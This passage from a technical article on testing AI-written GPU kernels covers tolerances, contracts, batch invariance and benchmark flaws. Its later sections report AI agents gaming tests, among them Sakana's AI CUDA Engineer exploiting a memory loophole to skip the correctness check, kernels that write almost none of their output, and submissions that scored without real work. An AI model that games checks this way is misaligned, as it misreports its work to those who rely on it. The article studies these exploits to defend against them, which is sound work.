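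With an fp16 accumulator, the same rule gives a tolerance of 256 × 0.00098, or 0.25 times the scale, so a kernel that is wrong by a fifth can pass. In bf16 the tolerance is twice the scale, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The bf16 sum of a thousand ones, which sticks at 256, also passes, because its error is 744 and the rule allows 988. The √N argument doesn't apply to this sum, since its errors all have the same sign, but the tolerance is too wide for the test to catch the problem.

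A test that takes ε from the kernel's own accumulator gives less precise kernels a looser tolerance. The remedy is to choose the required accumulator precision before setting the tolerance. Shah and Shrestha give a kernel fp16 inputs but require the accuracy of fp32 accumulation, with an error threshold of 0.02. An fp16 accumulator reaches an error of 0.035 at 2,048 terms and fails, though it would have passed under the tolerance for its own format, about 0.18.

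Veit proposes a different bound, N·ε·max|x|, where max|x| is the largest absolute value among the terms. It doesn't assume that errors cancel. For 4,096 terms, it is sixteen times as loose as the √N rule if max|x| equals the scale. It is much stricter for the thousand ones because it measures error against a single term rather than the total. It allows an error of 7.8, so the bf16 result fails. Neither rule suits every sum, so whoever writes the test has to know roughly what the data looks like.

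### Algebraic equivalence

Two kernels are algebraically equivalent if they would give the same results in exact arithmetic. *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a cp4space post by one of FpSan's developers, illustrates this with a loop that adds numbers one by one and a rewritten version that adds them in a tree. The two don't behave identically in floating point, but they are algebraically equivalent. The tiled softmax is also equivalent to the plain one, but the version without e⁻² isn't.

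Algebraic equivalence needs no tolerance, so a small error in the formula can't be mistaken for rounding error. But it ignores the effects of rounding and overflow. A bf16 kernel that adds a thousand ones and returns 256 is algebraically equivalent to one that returns 1,000. Softmax is also algebraically the same whether or not the kernel subtracts the highest score first, although the version that skips the subtraction can overflow.

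The standard can also reject good kernels. For example, a kernel may replace eˣ with a polynomial accurate to the last bit or two, because the chip evaluates polynomials quickly. The outputs are as good as before, but the two kernels are not equivalent under this standard because a polynomial isn't an exponential.

### A contract of listed properties

The description "fp8 attention kernel" doesn't specify which of the two fp8 formats the inputs have, whether the accumulator uses fp16 or fp32, or how the kernel handles data that doesn't fit the tiles. Veit lists four kernels that all match the description but whose outputs differ from one another by at least about 0.01. A test that used one of them as the reference, with a tolerance of 0.00001, would report the other three as faulty, although nobody had said which one was right.

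Veit's answer is to write the requirements down as a contract. Each contract has an identifier and states which operations it covers, what inputs it assumes, how the output must relate to a reference, the tolerance, how to compute the reference, how to run the test, and what pattern of errors reveals a violation. Veit defines twelve classes of contract in four families:

| Family | What the contracts require |
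|---|---|
| Precision | The kernel keeps the accumulator format it declares. It uses a stable method, so that large scores don't overflow. It treats the very smallest numbers as declared. In training, the scaling factors don't affect the final result. |
| Ordering | Every order of summation stays within a stated bound. The kernel declares whether repeated runs give identical bits. The number of chips that share the work doesn't affect the result beyond a tolerance. |
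| Compilation | A fused kernel matches the separate steps. Every setting an autotuner may choose gives the same result within a tolerance. The kernel works for all the shapes it claims to support. |
| Exceptional values | NaN and infinity pass through the kernel as declared. An index that points outside the data has a declared effect. |

Floating-point hardware returns NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as 0/0. Almost any calculation that receives a NaN also returns one, so a NaN in the output warns of an undefined result earlier in the computation. Veit cites tests in which a normalisation operation on AMD hardware replaced NaNs with plausible values based on nearby data, which removes this warning. A test with ordinary random inputs can't detect the problem because it never produces a NaN.

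One of Sarkar's examples violates the requirement on shapes. Suppose a softmax kernel always loads blocks of four scores and receives a row with only three, 1, 2 and 3. It should fill the spare place with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel fills it with 0, so the share for the score of 3 drops from 67 to 64 per cent. Rows of 256 leave no spare place, so the kernel handles them correctly. In Sarkar's tests, it passed all ten cases with regular shapes but failed six of ten with shapes chosen to lie at the boundaries.

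A kernel can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Veit writes three contracts for FlashAttention-3, a later version of the attention kernel described earlier: one for numerical error, one for shapes and one for determinism. If processing units add to a shared total as they finish, a kernel may stay within the error tolerance but give different bits on each run. Another kernel may give the same bits every time but the wrong results for queries of 96 numbers, a size it neither supports nor rejects.

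Veit argues that the tolerance in a contract should come from the number format and the operation, since a tolerance copied from an existing kernel's measured error merely certifies that kernel. That is sound advice, but Veit's own tolerance for fp8 attention doesn't clearly follow it. That tolerance is 0.005, about twice the error Veit reports for FlashAttention-3. Rounding a number to fp8 can change it by 6 per cent, and Veit doesn't show how to calculate a tolerance of half a per cent from that.

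Someone also has to decide which behaviours belong in the contract. Shah and Shrestha turned Veit's scheme into twelve automatic checks. Some need no tolerance, such as whether NaNs and infinities appear in the same places as in the reference and whether five runs give identical bytes. Shah and Shrestha argue that anyone who offers a kernel as a replacement for a particular PyTorch operation has promised that operation's behaviour, even if the kernel's author never meant it to handle NaNs. They also check whether a kernel turns the very smallest numbers into zero, but leave this out of their strictest count of broken kernels because production kernels often do it on purpose.

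### The same distribution of text

One standard compares kernels by the text users see rather than by the matrices they compute. Two kernels are the same by this standard if, for every prompt and sampling setting, each possible reply is as likely with one as with the other. The exact acceptance rule for draft models meets this standard, at least in exact arithmetic, but the faulty kernel that lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.5 doesn't.

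A rewritten kernel can return very different numbers from the original and still count as computing the same thing. Suppose the last kernel in the forward pass now adds 3 to every token's score. Its output would fail a direct numerical comparison, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the model gives each token the same probability as before, apart from rounding.

The effect of a rounding difference depends on the temperature. Near a score of 10, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If two tokens are tied and rounding raises one by a single step, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50 to 51.6 per cent. At temperature zero, the model always picks the raised token.

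Sampling is a slow way to find such shifts, because distinguishing 51.6 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence takes about 4,000 draws for one token after one prompt. Comparing the probabilities directly takes much less computation. Thinking Machines did this for a model whose training and serving programs used different kernels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. The divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in a run that trained successfully. It was exactly zero when Thinking Machines made the two programs agree bit for bit.

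### Why one prompt can get different replies at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. In September 2025 Thinking Machines ran a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

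A language model server can return different results for the same request because the batch it processes depends on what other users send at that moment. Given exactly the same batch, the server returns the same bits. People often attribute the variation to parallel processing units that add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines found that a language model's forward pass hardly ever works this way.

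Kernels vary their order of summation with batch size to keep the chip busy. Suppose a GPU has 108 processing units and a kernel has to sum the numbers in each of 500 rows. The kernel can give whole rows to each unit. With only four rows, this would leave 104 units idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several units and adds up the subtotals. A user's row is therefore summed in a different order when the GPU is serving few requests than when it is serving many.

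In one demonstration, Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs were extreme. If a kernel adds the products for this row in order, the running total climbs to about a billion before falling back, and at that size neighbouring fp32 numbers are 64 apart.

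A batch-invariant kernel produces the same bits for a request whatever other requests share its batch. This requires a fixed order of summation in the three operations that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the tokens into four pieces of 250 when four units are free and into a different number of pieces at other times. The batch-invariant version always splits them into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. With such kernels, all thousand replies about Feynman were identical.

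The serving program also has to keep to these cuts. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes the problem for SGLang, another open-source serving program. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive together and the program prefills up to 8,192 tokens at once. It takes all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other. If attention works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, the other prompt's second piece breaks after 144 tokens, at a point that depends on the length of an unrelated prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode holds the broken piece back and processes it whole in the next round.

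Less precise number formats make divergence far more common. Veit cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who ran one model in twelve set-ups that differed only in the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The outputs diverged for 96.6 per cent of the test questions in bf16, 73.0 per cent in fp16 and 2.2 per cent in fp32.

### The cost of batch invariance

Thinking Machines' batch-invariant matrix multiplication is about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's library. Serving a thousand short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with vLLM's ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

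LMSYS compares the 61.5 per cent slowdown, from 26 to 42 seconds, with a smaller one of its own. SGLang's deterministic mode took 34 per cent longer on average with two of its attention kernels and between 45 and 55 per cent longer with a third, written in Triton. LMSYS used far longer texts, so the smaller slowdown is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. If OpenAI's stack behaved similarly, a slowdown of a third would still more than cancel the 20 per cent that OpenAI saved. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and aims to reduce the slowdown to under 20 per cent.

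LMSYS checked reproducibility separately, in tests of 50 trials each. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced just one.

Neither program turns on batch invariance by default. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta. The feature now covers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but was earlier limited to NVIDIA's two newest generations of data-centre GPU. vLLM's developers list dozens of models they have checked, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B. In their task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), they ask for help with speed and include support for draft models among the "nice to have" items, commenting that "this might be hard". Checking several drafted tokens in one pass is another thing that can change the order in which the kernels sum numbers.

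SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* offers a deterministic mode with three attention kernels, one of which can't reuse the cached beginnings of earlier prompts in this mode. The mode also works above temperature zero. If the user supplies the same prompt and the same seed for the random draws, the reply is the same.

Outside tests have not always confirmed that the modes work. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested vLLM's initial version on several small models and found none of them batch-invariant, but didn't test the model for which its developers had claimed the property. In 2026 a user of SGLang reported that a model of about 400 billion parameters, split across eight GPUs, gave different output at batch sizes of 32 and 33 in deterministic mode. That is only one user's report, but LMSYS had warned that splitting a model across more than two GPUs would need further changes.

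### What a drop-in replacement needs

The kernels described so far show how little the standards overlap. Each row of the table compares the new kernel with the kernel or correct result it should reproduce.

| New kernel | Identical bits | Within tolerance | Same algebra | Contract | Same text distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds in a tree, fp32 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Returns x + x/2³⁰ instead of x | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
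| Adds a thousand ones in bf16 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Returns zeros for a softmax over 4,096 scores | No | Yes, at 0.01 | No | No | No |
| Uses an accurate polynomial for eˣ | No | Yes | No | Yes | Nearly |
| Copies a softmax that overflows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds 3 to every final score | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Thinking Machines objects to loosening atol and rtol until a failing test passes, because engineers can find and remove the cause of a numerical difference. The case for requiring identical bits is even stronger when an agent writes the kernels, because an agent makes many attempts and any tolerance lets some wrong ones through. Under this requirement, every difference counts as an error until someone explains it.

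The argument against requiring bitwise equality is that tiling, fusing and splitting sums all change the order of additions. FlashAttention would have failed a bitwise comparison with the attention kernel it replaced, and so would a correct kernel for a new chip whose matrix instructions add in a different order. Veit also cites a 37.9 per cent loss of throughput when FlashAttention-3's backward pass has to produce the same bits on every run, though that loss occurs in training, not serving.

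Much of this dispute conflates the requirement that a new kernel match the old kernel's bits with the requirement that a kernel match its own bits across runs or batches. Batch invariance is a requirement of the second kind, and it allows any order of summation as long as that order stays the same. Matching from run to run is easier still, because most kernels in the forward pass already do it. It also makes later faults easier to reproduce, so there is little reason to accept a new serving kernel that doesn't do it.

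Requiring a new kernel to match the old one's output bit for bit makes sense only for some rewrites, but some of those are valuable. In LMSYS's tests, CUDA graphs, which launch many kernels with a single command, made deterministic serving about 2.8 times as fast and left the outputs reproducible. Z.ai's repair of its cache transfers is another example. If an agent says that a change only moves data or removes waiting time, the output bits should stay the same, and any difference shows that the agent was wrong about the change.

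A kernel that reorders or fuses operations must satisfy a contract to count as a drop-in replacement, with the accumulator format fixed in advance and a tolerance derived from that format. An algebraic check is also useful because it can expose a wrong formula whose effect on the test data falls within the tolerance. If the check fails because the kernel deliberately uses an approximation, someone has to justify the approximation separately. Each contract covers only one kernel, so measuring the combined effect of many small differences on the model's replies still requires comparing token probabilities.

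Switching a kernel to a coarser number format is expected to push its outputs outside the old tolerance. Engineers then have to set a looser one, and they can only tell whether it is acceptable by checking the text the model generates.

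## How a wrong kernel passes its tests

A wrong kernel can pass its test in two ways. It may carry out the whole computation but get part of it wrong, with an error that none of the test inputs reveals. Or it may be a test exploit, which passes without doing the required work, for example by returning a stored answer or leaving most of its output unwritten. An exploit can arise without anyone intending it, because an agent that keeps the fastest passing kernel will tend to keep kernels that save time by skipping work.

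Better test inputs can expose an unintentional error, but they can't catch a kernel that reads the right answer from the test's memory, because that kernel will pass on any input.

### What KernelBench checks

KernelBench, released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark of AI-written kernels, and most others use much the same test. Each of its 250 tasks supplies a short PyTorch program, and the model has to write a faster replacement. Level 1 covers single operations, level 2 short sequences of operations, and level 3 whole networks.

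KernelBench runs the original and the replacement on five random inputs of one fixed shape and compares the outputs with allclose. The absolute and relative tolerances were both originally 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes the newer code, which sets both to 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16.

Besides ranking models, these tests serve as the reward when developers train models to write kernels, as Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker*. A model trained this way learns to write kernels that pass, and those kernels can be wrong where the test has gaps.

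### Errors that random inputs miss

A serious bug in the tiled softmax described earlier can go undetected because it affects only some inputs. If the kernel omits the correction for a new maximum, it computes a denominator of 2.736 instead of 1.553 for the row 1, 2, 3, 4 in blocks of two. It still computes the correct denominator for the row 3, 4, 1, 2, because the first block already contains the maximum and the running sum needs no correction.

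With random inputs, the bug is hard to see even when the maximum comes later. Suppose a row of 2,048 random numbers between 0 and 1 is split into two blocks of 1,024. The largest number in each block will be about 0.999, and the two maxima will typically differ by about 0.001. The missing factor is then e^(−0.001), or 0.999, so the denominator is wrong by about 0.05 per cent. Testing five thousand such rows instead of five would reveal little more. But in a running model, the scores in one block can be several units higher than those in another, which makes the error as large as in the row 1, 2, 3, 4.

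Du and colleagues measured how many faults KernelBench's test misses. They used mutation analysis, which plants small faults in correct programs and counts how many a test catches. They applied 124 rules for planting faults to correct versions of 188 KernelBench problems, written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. They counted only the 7,384 faults for which they could find a valid input that made the kernel fail. KernelBench's test, which uses five inputs, missed 16.9 per cent of these.

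| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus sign becomes a minus sign | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes change places | 14.4% |
| Semantic | The kernel breaks ties differently | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The kernel drops the elements left over after the last full block | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | A thread no longer waits for the others | 27.8% |
| Precision | The accumulator uses fp16 | 78.6% |

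The tests miss boundary faults because KernelBench's tensor shapes mostly divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements usually doesn't run. Faulty synchronisation rarely causes wrong results in small, regular workloads, and most losses of precision fall within the test's tolerance.

KernelBench can't detect some faults because it draws its random inputs between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, so leaving it out of a kernel changes nothing when every input is positive. A softmax that doesn't subtract the highest score first also goes undetected, because numbers below 1 can't make it overflow. Du and colleagues generated their faults by rule, so the percentages measure how well the test catches faults, not how often models that write kernels make them.

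Later steps of a computation can also hide an error in an earlier one. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel, written by an AI agent, that should add 64 numbers but stops its loop one step early and adds only 32. The program then applies GELU, a function that returns almost zero for any strongly negative input. With KernelBench's inputs, the full and partial sums are both strongly negative, so both become almost zero. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the right and wrong results never differed by more than 0.0005. The error would exceed a tolerance of 0.01 only if the partial sum rose above about −2.7, and in the simulation it never rose above −3.7.

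Drawing more inputs from the same distribution hardly helps. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, tested 838 CUDA kernels from three public collections. They rejected 177 kernels using five random inputs and 179 using 32. They rejected 309 using 32 inputs that included zeros, extreme values and unusual numbers at the edges.

### Planted bugs and a doubtful baseline

Sarkar tried to show that kernels can pass the usual check and fail a better one. The June 2026 preprint uses 24 small kernels. Fifteen are correct, and Sarkar planted a bug in each of the other nine, based on mistakes language models are known to make. One GELU kernel lacks the factor of 0.5, and one matrix multiplication overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. Sarkar's test varied the shapes, used two number formats and compared each output with a reference computed in 64-bit floating point, in 30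 trials for each kernel and format. It flagged all nine faulty kernels and passed all fifteen correct ones. Sarkar then added a correct FlashAttention kernel and one missing the softmax correction, and got the same pass/fail results on five types of GPU.

Nine out of nine is a weak result because the same person designed the test and chose the bugs. Sarkar acknowledges that the experiment doesn't measure how often a real model makes such mistakes. A more serious problem is that the preprint lists a "pass" on the standard check for all nine faulty kernels but doesn't report the shape, the tolerance or the run behind these results.

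Some of the reported passes are hard to believe. Without the factor of 0.5, the GELU kernel returns twice the correct value. For an input of 1, the correct value is 0.84, so the error is also 0.84, but allclose with tolerances of 0.01 allows an error of only 0.018. The kernel could pass only if every correct value in the test were within about 0.01 of zero. In Sarkar's own test, it was wrong in 29 of 30 cases.

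Li and colleagues tested the ten planted bugs with a KernelBench-style check, using five random inputs and tolerances of 0.01, and it caught all ten. They had adapted the check to Sarkar's kernels and don't say what shapes it used, so this isn't an exact repeat of KernelBench's test. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the standard check would pass all of Sarkar's faulty kernels.

Sarkar's claim holds up better for bugs that depend on input shape, such as the softmax described earlier that fills unused positions with 0.

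### How many accepted kernels are wrong

In August 2026, Shah and Shrestha examined kernels that models had written in earnest to find out how common wrong ones are. They used Dr. Kernel, a public set of 8,920 worked examples for training a model to write kernels, each of which ends in a Triton kernel. They selected types of operation such as matrix multiplication, attention and softmax, and excluded kernels that hadn't been accepted or that failed because of the compiler set-up. They ran ten of their twelve contract checks on the remaining 2,638 kernels. The other two checks need gradients or compiler data that the set doesn't provide.

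Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,043 (39.5 per cent) failed a check that involves no tolerance, and 62.1 per cent broke some part of the contract. KernelBench's original test accepts 93.7 per cent of the same kernels, including 1,487 that fail Shah and Shrestha's checks, and rejects only 14 that pass them. Even with the newer fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, it accepts 1,263 kernels that fail their checks.

The figure of 39.5 per cent depends heavily on one check, which puts NaNs and infinities into the input and requires them to reappear in the output wherever PyTorch would produce them. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 fail it. Without this check, the count drops to 229 kernels, or 8.7 per cent, and 62 of those didn't run at all, in some cases apparently because of the compiler set-up. The wider figure depends less on the check, falling from 62.1 to 42.9 per cent without it.

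The fairer figure depends on what the kernel is for. In normal operation, a serving kernel shouldn't receive a NaN, so one that mishandles NaNs will usually produce the same output as a correct one. The defect matters when another kernel fails, because it hides the NaN that would have revealed the failure.

Shah and Shrestha also traced by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's test had accepted and their own checks had rejected. They judged 16 plainly broken, 8 wrong only under a strict tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the audit. They later tightened their filters, which removed some such cases, but a kernel that their checks reject still isn't always broken.

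The audited kernels come from a training dataset that has no label for correctness, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as proof that a kernel had been accepted. At least one kernel with a recorded speedup had output they couldn't read. These kernels were never a laboratory's production code, so the audit's percentages can't be applied to a stack such as OpenAI's.

Three other counts use different kernels and define a wrong kernel differently. Shah and Shrestha checked 213 CUDA kernels from an archive that the company Sakana AI published. Biberstein and colleagues examined 6,988 kernels from the same archive with a tool that looks for any input on which a kernel and its reference produce different outputs. Li and colleagues retested the 548 kernels that had passed tests on five random inputs, this time using a wider range of inputs.

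| Study | Accepted kernels | What counts as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 in Triton | Breaks any part of the contract | 62.1% |
| Shah and Shrestha | The same | Fails a tolerance-free check | 39.5% |
| Shah and Shrestha | The same | Fails a tolerance-free check other than the one for NaN and infinity | 8.7% |
| Shah and Shrestha | 213 in CUDA | Breaks a part of the contract unrelated to precision, usually at a new shape | 20.2% |
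| Li and colleagues | 548 in CUDA | Fails on some fp32 input | 24.8% |
| Biberstein and colleagues | 6,988 in CUDA | Disagrees with the reference on some input, rounding aside | 8.6% |

The 8.7 and 8.6 per cent figures are close by coincidence. The 8.7 per cent includes kernels that give different bits on every run, while the 8.6 per cent counts kernels with wrong formulas. The 8.6 per cent is a minimum, because Biberstein and colleagues proved only 1,646 of the kernels fully correct and left most of the others undecided. But some of their 600 faulty kernels may fail only on inputs that no real model would produce.

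Li and colleagues found another 362 kernels that worked in fp32 but not in fp16 or bf16. Nearly all of these failed to run in the other formats, which is inconvenient but can't put a wrong number into a reply, and nobody had promised that they would support those formats. The 24.8 per cent also includes cases where the kernel and the reference follow different conventions. In one case, the kernel adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero and the reference doesn't, so their outputs differ on inputs that are almost zero.

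### Kernels that skip the work

Agarwal and colleagues came across test exploits while studying how much of a real workload AI-written kernels could speed up. For their September 2026 preprint, they ran 879 evaluations of kernels from several models, including GPT‑5.6, on the first 60 level-1 tasks of KernelBench.

One of these tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The average output is about 0.0000025, roughly 1/4,000 of the bf16 tolerance of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes, as in the earlier example with 4,096 scores. Four of the 60 tasks have outputs so small that zeros pass at 0.01. For two of them, including the softmax, zeros still pass at 0.0001.

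Two kernels in the study benefited from this gap. One seemed to run 283 times as fast as the baseline, but it had written only 0.3 per cent of its output. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation whose speed depends on memory. The other kernel split each row into 384 pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece separately, so each output row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its recorded speedup was 1.741 times, and it counted as the study's best result for two days.

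The kernel that left its output almost empty is clearly a test exploit, but the one that cut up the rows is harder to classify. A human programmer could leave out the step that joins the pieces in good faith, yet the kernel gets its speed from that omission. Neither kernel came from a model that had been rewarded in training for passing this test. KernelBench has a check against cheating, but it looks for calls to ready-made library functions, and these kernels didn't make any.

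Agarwal and colleagues propose three checks that don't depend on the size of the output. A tester can measure the error relative to the size of the whole result, count how much of the output the kernel has written, and check a property that the answer must have, such as softmax shares that add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. The study covers only two cases from one level of one benchmark, so it can't show how common such exploits are.

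Some wrong kernels skip work and still pass, however tight the test's tolerance is. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel that wrote its result to the same memory on every call, and they attribute its recorded speedup of 4.04 times to this shortcut. The kernel passes a test that checks each result before making the next call, but if a program keeps one result while it computes the next, the second overwrites the first.

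Li and colleagues describe a replacement for an image-recognition network. The replacement includes a custom CUDA kernel but never calls it. It runs PyTorch's own layers instead, so it passed all 24 of their scored tests. When they ran the unused kernel, its output had three dimensions instead of four, and the next layer stopped with an error.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known test exploit dates from February 2025, when Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language-model agents that turns PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and then improves them. Sakana claimed that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside users reported that some of the most impressive kernels were wrong or slower than the originals. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code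 that, in a number of cases, let kernels avoid the correctness check. The company said it would strengthen the evaluation and revise its claims.

A simple memory exploit is possible when a test runs the reference first, copies the answer elsewhere for comparison and releases the memory that held it. If the kernel then requests memory of the same size, the system often gives it the block just released, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that returns this block without writing anything passes the test, and it is extremely fast because it does no work.

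Shah and Shrestha mention other loopholes that researchers have documented in Sakana's system and in CUDA-L1, another kernel-writing system. For instance, a kernel may return a result that the GPU hasn't computed yet, so that the timer stops before the work begins. A kernel may also exploit an input that never changes.

After the episode, Sakana's researchers published a benchmark called robust-kbench in September 2025. It varies the settings and starting values of each task, so that a kernel fitted to one case fails on others, and it uses language models to screen kernels for errors. Shah and Shrestha agree with the researchers' diagnosis but object to the screening, because someone then has to measure how often the language model accepts wrong kernels, whereas a fixed comparison of bytes gives the same result whoever runs it.

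### What the benchmarks of 2026 changed

SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from NVIDIA, differs most from the test with five inputs and one shape. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, whose system led three of the benchmark's public rankings in November 2026, describe its rules in *CompoundingKernel*. The benchmark has 235 problems taken from 124 real models, with 3,957 combinations of problem and input shape, about 17 shapes per problem. NVIDIA's site checks each kernel on every shape and gives it no points for any shape on which it fails. It also times the kernels on its own GPUs at a fixed clock speed and refuses submissions that compile new code while they run.

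According to Qu and colleagues, SOL-ExecBench's developers rejected 14.5 per cent of their own agents' submissions, 589 in all, because those submissions scored without doing real work. It is unknown what share of submissions did the same without being caught.

Amazon's agents found such shortcuts too. Qu and colleagues say they noticed the shortcuts during the run and added new checks before submitting anything. All correctness checks run outside the model, and the agents never see the official scores. The median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, so people can't read the kernels as fast as the agents write them.

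One kernel in this project had passed its tests on every shape but overflowed in fp16 when Qu and colleagues gave it unusually large values. They replaced it, even though it ran at 1.62 times the baseline speed and the replacement ran at about half the baseline speed.

KernelBench-Verified, another benchmark from 2026, keeps KernelBench's tasks and shapes but multiplies the inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1 without telling the model. Multiplying by −1 exposes a missing ReLU. The benchmark also tightens the fp32 tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001. Du and colleagues report that under these stricter rules the kernels' speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so on average they no longer saved time.

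Du and colleagues then tested the new rules on faults they had planted themselves. The share caught rose by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.5 coming from the tighter tolerance and only 4.0 from all the hidden inputs combined. Because the shapes never change, these rules can't catch errors in the code that handles leftover elements, however many multipliers the benchmark adds.

Some benchmarks closed one loophole at a time. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a kernel task with a revised test. The earlier version let kernels store an output and return it on later calls. The current version refills the inputs before every timed call and checks the output afterward. If a test checks correctness first and measures speed later, a kernel can do the full computation during the check and skip it during the timed calls.

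### Which remedy meets which failure

To catch errors in leftover elements, the tester should include boundary shapes, such as rows of 1, 255 and 257 for a kernel that works in blocks of 256. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compares seven ways to choose inputs. Boundary shapes alone found 78 per cent of the faulty cases and raised no false alarms. In two softmax kernels that handled leftovers wrongly, the test found none of the failures with regular shapes only. With boundary shapes, it found all of them in one kernel and 62 per cent in the other.

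Testing with extreme values finds more errors but can also reject correct kernels. In the same comparison, it found 99 per cent of the faulty cases, with a false-alarm rate of 94 per cent. The rate was so high mainly because the test put NaNs into the input and then treated any NaN in the output as a failure. Shah and Shrestha avoid this by comparing the NaNs in the output with those in the reference output.

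Rounding also limits how extreme test inputs can be, and a better rule can't remove that limit. When a kernel adds large positive and negative numbers, they nearly cancel, leaving a small total with large rounding errors. The tolerance shrinks with the total, but the errors don't. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel could fail on a sum of 4,096 terms once they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300. A tester can still use large numbers of the same sign, because the tolerance then grows with the total.

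A tighter tolerance is the obvious way to catch wrong constants and coarse accumulators. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel and, for each operation and number format, set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For attention in fp16, this lowered the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023. Across seven kinds of planted bug, the new tolerances raised the share of faulty cases caught from 73.2 to 82.4 per cent, and raised the number of false alarms from 0 to 20 in 1,882 correct cases.

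New runs may produce more false alarms than Sarkar counted, because the count came from the same runs used to set the tolerances. The method also needs a trusted kernel for each operation, and a new operation may not have one. The √N bound avoids both problems, but the tester has to estimate the scale of the data. For the softmax over 393,216 numbers, the outputs are too small for a fixed tolerance to work, so the tester has to measure the error relative to the output.

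Some failures can't be measured as an amount of numerical error, so changing the tolerance doesn't help detect them. Examples are a lost NaN, a result that changes from run to run, and two calls that share the same memory. Checks that don't use a tolerance catch these failures, but only if someone has thought to test for the property.

The remedy for exploits such as Sakana's is to isolate the grader. The kernel runs in a separate process that cannot access the reference output, the comparison code or the timer, and it receives fresh inputs and cleared memory on every call. But isolation would not have stopped the softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output, because that kernel did not interfere with the grader. It passed because the tolerance was too wide for the task.

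Most of these remedies add tests, but the choice of inputs matters more than their number. Du and colleagues used their results to pick two inputs for each problem, and these caught 98.0 per cent of planted faults, compared with 83.1 per cent for KernelBench's five. Two inputs caught 94.8 per cent of faults that had not been used to choose them. The best pairs usually combined an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness.

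A row in rising order can expose a softmax that doesn't correct its running sum, because each new block brings a new maximum. Boundary shapes and NaNs won't expose it. For 2,048 numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 and processed in two blocks, the denominator comes out 24 per cent too large. The largest share is only 0.0008, though, so the kernel still passes at a tolerance of 0.01 and narrowly fails at 0.0001. The shares add up to 0.80 instead of 1, so a test of their sum catches the error easily.

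Someone has to suspect the bug before writing such a test, and exposing the next bug may require a different row. *LARK* (2026), which describes a system for proving kernels correct, points out that even the strictest tests cover only the inputs someone has tried.

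## The Floating-Point Sanitizer: checking a kernel's algebra with integers

Random tests often miss a softmax kernel that leaves out its correction factor, because the error is smaller than the test's tolerance. The Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan) needs no tolerance because it replaces a kernel's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, in which (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Two kernels with equivalent formulas then normally return the same bits, however they group their additions, and a kernel with a wrong formula almost always returns different bits.

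Goucher and Pawel Szczerbuk developed FpSan, which is only for testing, for the Triton compiler. In the May 2026 cp4space post that sets out the theory, Goucher admits that the tool has none of the qualities people expect of a compiler feature, since it changes what a program computes and makes it slower.

### From floats to payloads

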